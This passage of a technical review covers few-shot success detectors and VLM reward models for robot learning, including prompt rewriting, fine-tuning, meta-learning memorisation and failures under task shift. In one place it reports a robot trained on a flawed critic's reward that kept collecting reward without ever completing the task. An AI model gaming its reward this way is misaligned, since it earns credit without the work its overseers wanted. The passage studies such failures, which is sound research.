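Under this scoring rule, an instruction that makes the critic reject everything scores 1, and the best possible score is 1.01. An instruction scores higher than total rejection only if its false-positive rate is below a hundredth of its true-positive rate. Searches that reached total rejection rarely recovered, so the researchers ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

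The table shows the critic's error rates with the original and the rewritten instructions. In PickPlace-Can, the robot puts a can into its container. In the two nut tasks, it places a nut on a peg, and in Stick-Pull, it pulls a box with a stick.

| Task | False positives, before → after | True positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
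| Stick-Pull | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

On PickPlace-Can, the score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. With the original Assemble-Nut instruction, the critic accepted unfinished attempts more often than finished ones. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a robot using the critic's answers as reward at every step, the robot collected increasing reward but never completed the task.

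These rates come from the same three demonstrations that the search used, so they don't show how the instructions perform on new videos. The negatives come only from the early parts of successful attempts, so none shows a can that ends up in the wrong place. The original PickPlace-Can instruction asked for the can to be in its corresponding container, one of four. The rewritten one accepts any compartment, but that change could not lower its score on these demonstrations.

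Some rewritten instructions rely on details of the simulator. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, and the one for Stick-Pull requires the box to be close to a green ball. These are presumably the simulator's markers for the target position, which a real kitchen doesn't have. FLO randomised the arm in its training data to prevent such shortcuts, but three demonstrations from one simulator can't rule them out.

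However, the markers aren't essential to the method. Two other searches for the coffee-machine task produced instructions that never mention the dot, and robots trained with them reached similar success rates.

The new instructions helped robots learn, raising success rates by up to 40% on the four MetaWorld tasks. The critic outperformed RoboCLIP, GVL and the other VLM rewards it was compared with. Training also improved on PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square, even though the critic missed 93% of the positive clips for NutAssembly-Square. Missed successes do less harm than false positives. The critic may also miss fewer successes during training, because it judges only complete attempts, when the gripper has had more time to let go of the nut.

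On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward used ten demonstrations and did about as well as a hand-written success test. After about 100 attempts, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The experiment covered only one task with three training runs, and the robot started with the lid already in hand.

### Fine-tuning on one success per task

Examples can also change the model's parameters. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built *ProcVLM* by training an existing VLM with 2 billion parameters on about 400,000 robot recordings from 30 datasets. A larger VLM had divided each recording into steps such as grasping a cup and placing it on a plate. ProcVLM learned to list the steps that remain and then estimate how much of the task is complete. An attempt counts as a success if the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold.

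Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one successful recording of each new task. This setting is less extreme than FLO's because one recording contains many images, and the earlier ones show the task unfinished. They tested the model on real robot attempts from RoboFAC, which includes many kinds of failure. Some test videos may come from camera angles that the training recordings didn't cover.

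They measured success detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the successes and failures that the detector classified correctly, $FP$ counts false positives and $FN$ counts missed successes. A perfect detector scores 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Unlike accuracy, MCC gives no credit for always choosing the more common answer. If half the attempts were successes and the detector had the same accuracy $a$ on both classes, MCC would equal $2a-1$.

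| Model | No examples | One success per task | Plus one example of each failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcVLM | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.805 |
| ProcVLM without the list of remaining steps | – | 0.760 | – |
| Original VLM, with the list | – | 0.595 | – |
| Original VLM, without the list | – | 0.685 | – |
| Robometer | 0.452 | 0.444 | 0.449 |

One successful recording per task raised ProcVLM's score from 0.667 to 0.792. If the classes were balanced and the error rates equal, accuracy would have risen from about 83% to 90%. Adding failures helped only slightly, perhaps because each successful recording already contains many images of the unfinished task.

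Robot pretraining raised the score by almost 0.2, from 0.595 to 0.792, when the model had to list the remaining steps, but by only 0.075 when it didn't. Listing the steps helped the pretrained model and hurt the original VLM, so pretraining and step listing work mainly in combination.

The original VLM with one success per task (0.685) also did about as well as ProcVLM with no examples (0.667). For these tasks, a handful of recordings seems to have helped about as much as pretraining on 400,000 recordings of other tasks. The results have no error margins, so small differences like this one may be noise. The original VLM's score with no examples is also missing, so the benefit of examples without robot pretraining is unknown.

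Robometer, another robot reward model, did not improve with fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues suggest that its training on comparisons between recordings makes it harder to adapt from a few demonstrations. The three scores are so close that the fine-tuning may have been too weak to change the model much.

Liu and colleagues also had little success fine-tuning the Robo-Dopamine reward model on three to five demonstrations per task. The model improved on some simulated tasks and got worse on others, such as closing a door. The team was training robots from scratch, which probably exposes a reward model to stranger behaviour than the recordings in RoboFAC do. So whether light fine-tuning works seems to depend heavily on the model and on how robots will use it.

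### Detectors that use no examples

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter VLM on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns to predict progress and success for every frame, and to judge which of two recordings shows the task done better. These comparisons let it learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels. Some training pairs match a video with an instruction from another task, much as FLO borrows negatives. Others include a successful video with part of it played backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

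Liang and colleagues report that robots trained using Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained using the best alternative, depending on the application.

RoboReward, from Lee and colleagues (2026), scores a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). In MetaWorld tests by Gumbsch and colleagues, it led to no meaningful learning, even when scores of 4 and 5 both counted as success. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that its training on real robot videos doesn't carry over to simulation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that it also struggled to tell near-successes from successes on a real robot.

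TOPReward does without robot training altogether. It gives an ordinary VLM the video and a statement that the robot completes the task, then asks whether the statement is true. The reward is

$$r_t=\log P(\text{True}\mid \ell,\,o_{1:t}),$$

the log-probability that the model's next word is "True". The model never has to express progress as a number. This makes a large difference with Qwen3-VL-8B, whose rank correlation with the true order of frames was 0.87, compared with 0.22 for GVL.

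Chen and colleagues detected success by combining such probabilities from several prompts. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts by small, inexpensive robot arms, this method had an AUC of 0.939 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer reached 0.930 and GVL 0.728.

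In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested more detectors on shared sets of videos. The paper's own detector, also called RoboJev, is a 27-billion-parameter VLM trained on 52,598 recorded attempts. One test set has 268 attempts by the SO-101, a small robot arm, in the same physical setup as some of the training data. The other has 459 attempts from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that were not in the robot training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%.

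| Detector | SO-101: AUC / balanced accuracy | New settings: AUC / balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.993 / 95.2% | 0.890 / 78.2% |
| The same VLM before robot training | 0.979 / 88.1% | 0.900 / 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.987 / 93.3% | 0.862 / 77.8% |
| Robometer | 0.777 / 67.7% | 0.818 / 59.8% |

The models received unequal inputs. RoboJev and its base VLM received ten frames, plus final views from other cameras where available, while GPT-6 Astra received four frames and Robometer received the whole video. GPT-6 Astra also labelled some of RoboJev's training data.

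Robot training clearly helped on the familiar setup, but in new settings the original VLM did as well as RoboJev or slightly better. Robometer's AUC of 0.777 on the SO-101 is also far below the 0.930 that Chen and colleagues measured with similar arms. A detector's score on one set of videos is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, even when the robots are similar.

Chen did not test RoboJev as a reward. It would also be slow for planning, because one judgement takes about 0.26 seconds on a high-end processor. Judging 200 candidate plans one after another would take about 51 seconds, and a planner may do this several times before each action. Processing many videos at once would be faster, but FLO's tiny network is far better suited to planning. Most systems that use a VLM as a reward query it only once per attempt.

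### When examples add something that words do not

Examples may add little when a task is easy to describe. RoboJev's evaluation includes 80 attempts at two tasks left out of its robot training, unclipping a cable and placing a ring on a peg. GPT-6 Astra used four frames and the instruction to judge whether each attempt succeeded, with 96.3% balanced accuracy.

Examples seem more useful for showing what success looks like in a particular setting. The instruction "close the tap" is clear, but it doesn't specify how a closed tap looks in a given simulator from a given angle. VLMeg's reference images show this. RoboJev's gain on the familiar SO-101 setup fits this explanation, although it came from far more than a few examples.

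A detector may also rank attempts well but set the wrong threshold for success. In new settings, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 82% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was only 60%. With TOPReward, successful attempts had an average log-probability of −1.68, a probability of about 0.19, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject a typical success.

A better task description would not necessarily fix this, because the problem lies in the detector's scores. A few labelled attempts from the user's robot would show where to put the cut-off. They should include failures, since successes alone don't show how high a failure can score.

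Demo2Reward's demonstrations instead replaced a long process of trying different wordings. Everything the critic gained from them fits into a paragraph of text, which a user could in principle have written, but only by knowing how the critic misreads the scene. For example, one successful instruction calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matches how the VLM sees it.

Some goals are hard to put into words, such as a particular way of laying a table. Five photographs can show roughly how far the fork may be from the plate and how much its angle may vary. Few-shot examples should have the greatest advantage over an instruction for goals like this, but the tests above mostly use goals that a short sentence describes well. Gumbsch, Liu, Feng and their colleagues also did not compare their systems with a meta-trained classifier like FLO, so it is unclear which would learn a hard-to-describe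 goal better from the same five images.

An instruction can also rule out mistakes that successful examples never show. Three demonstrations of a can going into the correct container don't show that the other containers are wrong, although the original instruction made this clear. A system that rewrites the user's words should therefore keep the original requirements unless the user agrees to drop them.

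## Failures on tasks outside the meta-training distribution

All three of FLO's experiments tested it on tasks that were new in only some respects. In the object-arranging experiment, Xie and colleagues held out whole objects. In the navigation experiment, they tested new combinations instead, because VizDoom had too few objects to hold any back as targets.

| Experiment | New in the tests | Familiar from meta-training |
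|---|---|---|
| Object arrangement | Both objects and all distractors | The kinds of relation between two objects |
| Rope shaping | The target shape | The procedure that generates shapes, and the simulated scene |
| Navigation | The combination of target and distractors, and their positions | Every target object |

The FLO experiments did not test any new kind of goal. For example, they never tested whether the arrangement classifier could tell if a cup was inside a bowl or a napkin was folded. FLO's success rates therefore show how well it learns new instances of familiar kinds of goal, and a user's request could fall outside those kinds in several ways.

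### Unfamiliar images

The most common failure in the arrangement experiment happened when the table held distractor objects that the network had never seen, although meta-training had included other distractors. The two objects to be arranged were also new, so novelty alone doesn't explain the failure. One plausible reason is that the five photographs repeatedly show the fork and the plate correctly arranged but give little information about a distractor such as a corkscrew. If a filter that responds to the fork also responds to the corkscrew, the classifier gets the wrong coordinates.

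Xie and colleagues suggested training on more varied images but didn't test this fix. The cause of the failure is easy to check by removing the corkscrew from the table. If the classifier works again, the goal didn't cause the failure. The vision-language model that misjudged successes with unusual arm poses in Liu and colleagues' test probably failed for a similar reason.

### Goals that depend on an ignored factor

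A classifier can also fail on images that look familiar if the goal depends on information it has learned to ignore. FLO's network, for example, has learned to ignore the rope's color and the arm's position, so it can fail when a user wants a red rope in a circle or the arm parked clear of the table.

Suppose the features $\phi(o)$ no longer record colour at all, and only the last layer adapts to the new goal. Two images that differ only in the rope's colour then have identical features, so

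$$\phi(o_{\text{red}})=\phi(o_{\text{blue}})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(o_{\text{red}})=g(o_{\text{blue}}),$$

whatever examples the user provides. With five equally common rope colours, four out of five circles that this classifier accepts would be the wrong colour. Fifty more photographs of red circles wouldn't change that, and neither would photographs of blue circles labelled as failures, because no last layer can give different answers for identical inputs. Adapting the whole network could in principle recover the colour, which is still in the pixels, but a few gradient steps on five images are unlikely to do it.

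This classifier appears to work because its outputs are confident and consistent, and it gets the shape right every time. A test set that varies only the shape would not reveal the problem.

### Examples that fit more than one goal

Suppose every photograph shows the fork to the right of the plate and also on a blue cloth. The user may care about the plate (call this goal $R$) or about the cloth (goal $B$). Let $q_R$ be the chance that a success at $R$ happens to be on a blue cloth, and $q_B$ the chance that a success at $B$ happens to be to the right of the plate. After $K$ such photographs, the odds between the two goals are

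$$\frac{P(R\mid\text{photographs})}{P(B\mid\text{photographs})}=\frac{P(R)}{P(B)}\left(\frac{q_R}{q_B}\right)^{K}.$$

If the two coincidences are equally likely, the last factor is 1 for every $K$. A learner whose earlier tasks were all about relative position might start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the plate, and those odds would be the same after five photographs or fifty.

A single photograph that distinguishes between the two goals changes the odds far more. Suppose the user means the cloth and adds a success with the fork on the blue cloth but to the left of the plate. If users never made mistakes, this photograph would rule out $R$. If one photograph in 100 shows a failure by mistake, $R$ is still possible. Under $B$, the photograph is a real success in which the fork happens to be left of the plate. If that coincidence has a probability of one half, the photograph has a probability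 of $0.99\times 0.5=0.495$. Under $R$, it is a mistake that happens to be on a blue cloth, and if that coincidence also has a probability of one half, the result is $0.01\times 0.5=0.005$. The ratio is 99, so one such photograph brings the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of $R$ down to even, and a second makes them 99 to 1 in favour of the cloth.

The user might also want both $R$ and $B$. Under that narrower goal, both features would appear in every one of the original photographs, whereas under $R$ or $B$ alone they would appear together only half the time. If the photographs are independent, each one doubles the odds of the narrower goal relative to either of the others, and all five multiply them by 32. But if the cloth was already on the table and the user took all five in one sitting, they provide about as much evidence about the cloth as a single photograph, and the factor is closer to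 2. The images don't show whether the user chose the cloth or just never removed it.

FLO doesn't compute these odds, and its response to such photographs depends on how its features encode the cloth. A small extension of the earlier two-parameter classifier shows this. It has one feature for "right of the plate", one for "blue cloth", and a starting bias of −7, and it is adapted on five photographs in which both features are +1. If the network encodes the absence of a feature as 0, the adapted classifier gives 0.95 to an image with only one of them, so either feature is enough. If it encodes absence as −1, the same image scores 0.12, so both are required. The encoding therefore determines whether the classifier learns "either" or "both" from the same photographs, and the user may have meant neither.

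### Learners that ignore the examples

The photographs make no difference at all if the network has stopped using them. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* calls this the memorisation problem. In FLO's notation, complete memorisation means that

$$f_L(\mathcal{D}^{+},o;\theta)=f_L(\mathcal{D}'^{+},o;\theta)$$

for any two support sets. Such a model can do well on new images of its training tasks, because it has stored their answers in $\theta$, but it has nothing stored for a new task.

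One experiment in the paper shows how this happens. The network had to estimate how far an object had turned from a reference orientation, which differed from object to object. The support set showed the reference, but with only 50 training objects the network could memorise all 50 orientations and ignore the support set. Networks that memorised had lower training error than networks that used the support set, so selecting a network by its training loss would have favoured those that memorised.

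When each Omniglot character kept the same label in every task instead of having its label shuffled, MAML's accuracy with 20 classes and one example of each was only 7.8%, compared with 5% for random guessing. With five examples per class, accuracy averaged 50.7% but varied greatly between runs.

Their remedy adds random noise to the parameters that the inner loop leaves alone, and adds a penalty to the outer loss:

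$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,r(\theta)\big).$$

Here $q(\theta)$ is the distribution of the noisy parameters, $r(\theta)$ is a fixed standard distribution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. This term penalises storing answers in the parameters but not reading them from the support set. With this penalty, Omniglot accuracy rose to 83.3% with one example and 94.1% with five. The gain on miniImageNet was smaller, from 26.3% to 43.6% with one example per class, and comparing images with their nearest neighbour gave 41.1%. The weight $\beta$ needs tuning, because too small a value permits memorisation and too large a value stops the network from learning what it needs. Ordinary weight decay was not enough to prevent memorisation.

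FLO guards against memorized labels mainly by using photographs that are a success for one task and a failure for another, but only some of the photographs in the arrangement data are shared between tasks. The data has about 8,540 labels on 5,490 images, so at least roughly four in ten photographs must belong to just one task, and the network could memorize their labels.

Still, FLO probably didn't memorise. Its 20 test tasks used 10 pairs of objects, so there were about two goals per pair. A classifier that ignored the photographs would have sent the robot to the same arrangement for both goals and completed about half the tasks at best, whereas FLO seems to have completed about 70%. A larger or more varied set of tasks wouldn't necessarily be as safe from memorisation. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) warns that designing tasks that no single model can solve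 takes a lot of work and has to be redone for each problem.

### How far accuracy falls

Most measurements of task shift come from image classification, and the older ones are discouraging. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) trained few-shot learners on ImageNet and tested them on images of diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Every meta-learning method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, by 12.8% on average, and in some cases worse than a network with random weights. Accuracy fell as the images became less like everyday photographs. Methods designed for such shifts lost the advantage they had shown on milder ones.

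Large pretrained encoders have since improved results on everyday photographs, but the system that Fifty and colleagues built on one still barely beat guessing on chest X-rays. Fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' comparison also used labelled examples of every class, and a user of FLO doesn't provide those.

A test with shoes is closer to goal inference because its tasks are yes-or-no questions. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, defined each task by two attributes, and a shoe counts as positive only if it has both. In one version, the training and test tasks draw on the same 36 attributes. In the other, the test tasks use attributes that no training task was about. The table shows accuracy in percent with examples of both positives and negatives:

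| Method | 10 per class, familiar attributes | 10 per class, new attributes | 5 per class, familiar attributes | 5 per class, new attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 88.4 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 74.7 |
| MetaOptNet (SVM) | 87.8 | 79.7 | 85.1 | 72.8 |
| First-order MAML | 81.9 | 72.9 | 80.1 | 68.1 |

The images are still shoes, so unfamiliar pictures can't be the main reason for the drop. More likely, the networks had learned to ignore attributes that never determined a label, as FLO's network does with colour. Some of the new attributes may also be harder to see. The drop is about 12 points with five examples per class and 8 or 9 with ten, so the extra examples partly made up for what the features lacked.

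The number of training tasks mattered almost as much. With the same attributes in training and testing, cutting the number of tasks from 1,000 to 50 lowered the accuracy of prototypes with five examples per class from 86.6% to 77.7%.

In *Adapting to High Dimensional Concept Space with Metalearning*, Gupta (2025) varied the difficulty of the concepts to be learned. Each task was a logical rule, such as "feature 1 and not feature 4, or feature 7", applied to strings of 8, 16 or 32 binary features, with five positive and five negative examples. Nesting the rules more deeply, from three levels to seven, did little to lower the meta-learners' accuracy. With 32 features, the accuracy of all methods collapsed, and only a version that took ten gradient steps per task ever got above 60%, where guessing gives about 50%.

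This happened even though the new tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks, with rules drawn from the same grammar. Gupta says that he barely tested other grammars. His explanation is that more features make the loss surface rougher, but the paper is inconsistent about which methods work best on a rougher surface. In the abstract, he favours methods that use second derivatives, but in the results with 16 and 32 features, extra first-order steps work better.

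A learner that sees only positive examples can also mistake a coincidence for part of the goal. A random binary feature has the same value in all five examples about one time in 16. If only one feature out of 8 matters, the other seven produce about 0.4 misleading coincidences on average. With 32 features the average is about 1.9, and photographs of a kitchen vary in far more than 32 ways. Five examples can be enough only because meta-training has taught the learner to ignore most of these features. This also makes it impossible to ask for the red rope, so a designer who wants to support more kinds of goal should expect to need more examples for each.

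### What broader training buys

The obvious response is to train on more kinds of task. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Meta-Dataset* with ten image datasets. They trained each method once on ImageNet alone and once on eight of the datasets together, but never on traffic signs or MSCOCO (photographs of everyday objects). The table shows accuracy in percent, first with ImageNet alone and then with all eight. Proto-MAML starts its last layer from prototypes and then adapts it by gradient descent.

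| Test images | Part of the broader training set | Prototypes | First-order MAML | Proto-MAML | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | Yes | 60.0 → 79.6 | 55.6 → 83.9 | 63.4 → 82.7 | 60.9 → 71.1 |
| Quick drawings | Yes | 49.0 → 64.9 | 44.0 → 59.7 | 51.5 → 66.8 | 42.6 → 47.1 |
| Traffic signs | No | 47.1 → 46.5 | 50.9 → 42.9 | 48.8 → 52.4 | 66.8 → 66.7 |
| MSCOCO | No | 41.0 → 39.9 | 35.3 → 29.4 | 43.7 → 41.7 | 34.9 → 35.2 |

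Broader training helped a great deal with new classes of handwritten characters, quick drawings and aircraft, whose images differ a lot from ImageNet's. It brought no consistent gain on birds, textures, fungi or flowers, although those datasets were also in the training set. On the two datasets left out of training, it mostly made no difference or did harm. Fine-tuning beat every meta-learner on traffic signs by at least 11 points. So adding "inside" and "on top of" to FLO's relations would probably help with new containers and new stacks, but these results give little reason to expect it to help with folded napkins.

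More varied surroundings can't replace more varied goals either. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained agents that adapt their behaviour to the rewards they receive. These are policies, not goal classifiers, but the training problem is similar. A simulated walker practised with 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, always with the same reward for walking forward. It adapted well to new bodies, but the standard meta-learned agent didn't follow rewards for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. Because the reward never varied in training, the agent could do well without learning to use it, which is memorisation again.

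MetaBFM, the method the paper proposes, also trains on objectives that it generates without reward labels. It kept improving on all three new walker goals, but needed many more attempts than the two per task used in training. On the five held-out tasks of MetaWorld, a simulated manipulation benchmark, it failed too. It adapted well when the new goal was only to reach a hidden target, a movement it had trained on. Training FLO's arrangement classifier on more kitchens would make it better at arranging objects in kitchens, but this evidence suggests that the extra training wouldn't help with other kinds of goal.

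### Robot reward models on unfamiliar tasks

Robot reward models are trained on a far wider range of tasks, and the best of them now generalize well by some measures. To test Robometer, Liang and colleagues recorded 976 attempts at three institutions. The recordings cover six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from Robometer's training data. On successful attempts, predicted progress had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time, compared with 0.92 on held-out recordings from the training datasets, so by this measure Robometer did no worse on new robots and scenes.

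Telling good attempts from bad ones is harder. For this they used Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs of attempts at the same task, $C$ the number that the model puts in the right order and $D$ the number it puts in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 and the best version of RoboReward 0.50. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that the models ordered 82% and 75% of the pairs correctly. On RoboFAC, a separate collection of failures and corrections, Robometer's score fell to 0.44.

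Fine-tuning on RoboFAC, which has about 11,000 recordings, raised that score to 0.80. Feng and colleagues saw no improvement from fine-tuning the same model on one success per task, so fine-tuning may need much more data than a user would provide.

On an unfamiliar task, a classifier can also mistake success at a different task for success at the intended one. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. During training on a real robot, these scores ended attempts early and rewarded the mistake. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, compared with 85% when Robometer supplied the reward. On a two-stage task, RoboReward's errors left the robot at 20%, while Robometer brought it to 70%. A fork classifier that responds to a corkscrew would cause the same problems.

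### Choosing better examples

If the user's photographs are ambiguous, the simplest remedy is to vary them on purpose. Two photographs that differ in everything except the goal would remove every coincidental similarity, which five taken at random rarely do. A user could change the cloth, move the plate, shift the arm and add some clutter between the two photographs. The reasoning is sound, but none of these studies tested it by comparing varied and unvaried photographs for a goal classifier. Variety also helps only if the classifier has learned to use it, as the better of Grant and colleagues' two networks had.

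Keeping support sets fixed during meta-training, instead of varying them, usually helps with new classes, but Setlur and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy on familiar ones. The result comes from ordinary image classification. If it also holds for goal classifiers, a designer who tests only on familiar kinds of goal would reject a choice that might help with unfamiliar ones.

A negative example can distinguish between goals that fit the successes equally well. If the successes all show a fork to the right of a plate on a blue cloth, a photograph of the fork to the left of the plate on the same cloth, labelled as a failure, rules out the goal "on the blue cloth". The goal could still be "right of the plate" or "right of the plate and on the blue cloth", so the user would need one more photograph to decide between them, such as a success on a white cloth.

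FLO can't make good use of a negative without changes. In one gradient step, an image with label $y$ affects the parameters in proportion to

$$y-f(o;\theta).$$

With the starting bias of −7, the network initially gives every image a probability of about 0.0009. In the first step, a success therefore contributes 0.999 and a failure −0.0009, about a thousandth as much. Failures have almost no effect until the second step, after the successes have raised the scores. In the version of the example where either feature was enough, the fork on the blue cloth but left of the plate scores 0.95 after one step. Two more steps on all six photographs lower its score to about 0.4, while a fork to the right of the plate on a different cloth stays at about 0.8. To do this reliably, FLO would need meta-training with several inner steps and some failures in its support sets.

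Training on failures has given encouraging results, but not from just one or two examples. Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer with and without failed attempts. With progress labels alone, the rank correlation on new robots and scenes was 0.31. Learning from comparisons between attempts raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The correlation between progress and time on successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so a test on successes alone would not have shown the improvement. When Feng and colleagues added one example of each failure type to a model that already had one success per task, the gain was slight.

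Negative examples don't make up for missing features either. Setlur and colleagues' shoe classifiers had as many negative examples as positive ones and still scored 8 to 12 points lower on new attributes.

### Recognising an unfamiliar task

A classifier that can't learn a goal should ideally decline to score it. None of the studies above allows this, as they all require an answer for every image, so how well it would work is mostly a matter of argument. Different checks would catch different problems:

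- **Comparing the user's photographs with the meta-training images.** If their features are far from anything in training, the images are unfamiliar. A red rope would pass this check, because ropes of that colour were in the training data.
- **Leaving one photograph out.** Adapt to four, then score the fifth. A low score suggests that the classifier hasn't found what the photographs share. A classifier that accepts everything would pass.
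- **Swapping the photographs for those of another task.** If the scores barely change, the network is ignoring its examples.
- **Adapting several classifiers that start from different parameters.** Where they disagree about a new image, the photographs probably fit more than one goal. If all of them ignore colour, they will agree and be wrong together.

A model's uncertainty about its own output may be a poor substitute for such checks. Liang and colleagues compared ways of detecting failed attempts on seven tasks with real robots. A method based on token uncertainty, or how unsure a model is of its next output, had an average F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for Robometer. Detecting a failed attempt isn't the same as detecting an unfamiliar task, but both require a signal that rises when something is wrong.

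Every check also needs a threshold, and setting it on validation tasks, as FLO does for its reward, is risky. Setlur and colleagues ranked successive versions of a network by accuracy on validation tasks and on test tasks with different classes. On some benchmarks the two rankings were only weakly related, and late in one training run they were slightly negatively related. Choosing the version that did best in validation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points on FC100. That loss is small, but a threshold for abstaining has to work on tasks unlike those used for validation.

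Asking the user deals with ambiguity more directly. Singh and colleagues' robot asked about its highest-scoring images over hours of practice. For an ambiguous goal, it would make more sense to ask before practice starts, about an image that satisfies some of the candidate goals but not others. For example, the robot could show the user a fork to the right of the plate on a white cloth. If the user says "yes", only "right of the plate" remains. If the user says "no", the goal is either "on the blue cloth" or both together, and a second question, about a fork to the left of the plate on the blue cloth, settles which. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of equally likely goals, so three questions can distinguish eight.

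The robot can ask only about differences that its features represent, so if its network ignores colour, it won't ask whether the rope must be red. The user might reveal this anyway by rejecting a circle of blue rope that scored 0.95. If the classifier still gives blue circles 0.95 after training on that answer, more photographs of this kind won't help, and the developers need to add tasks in which colour matters.
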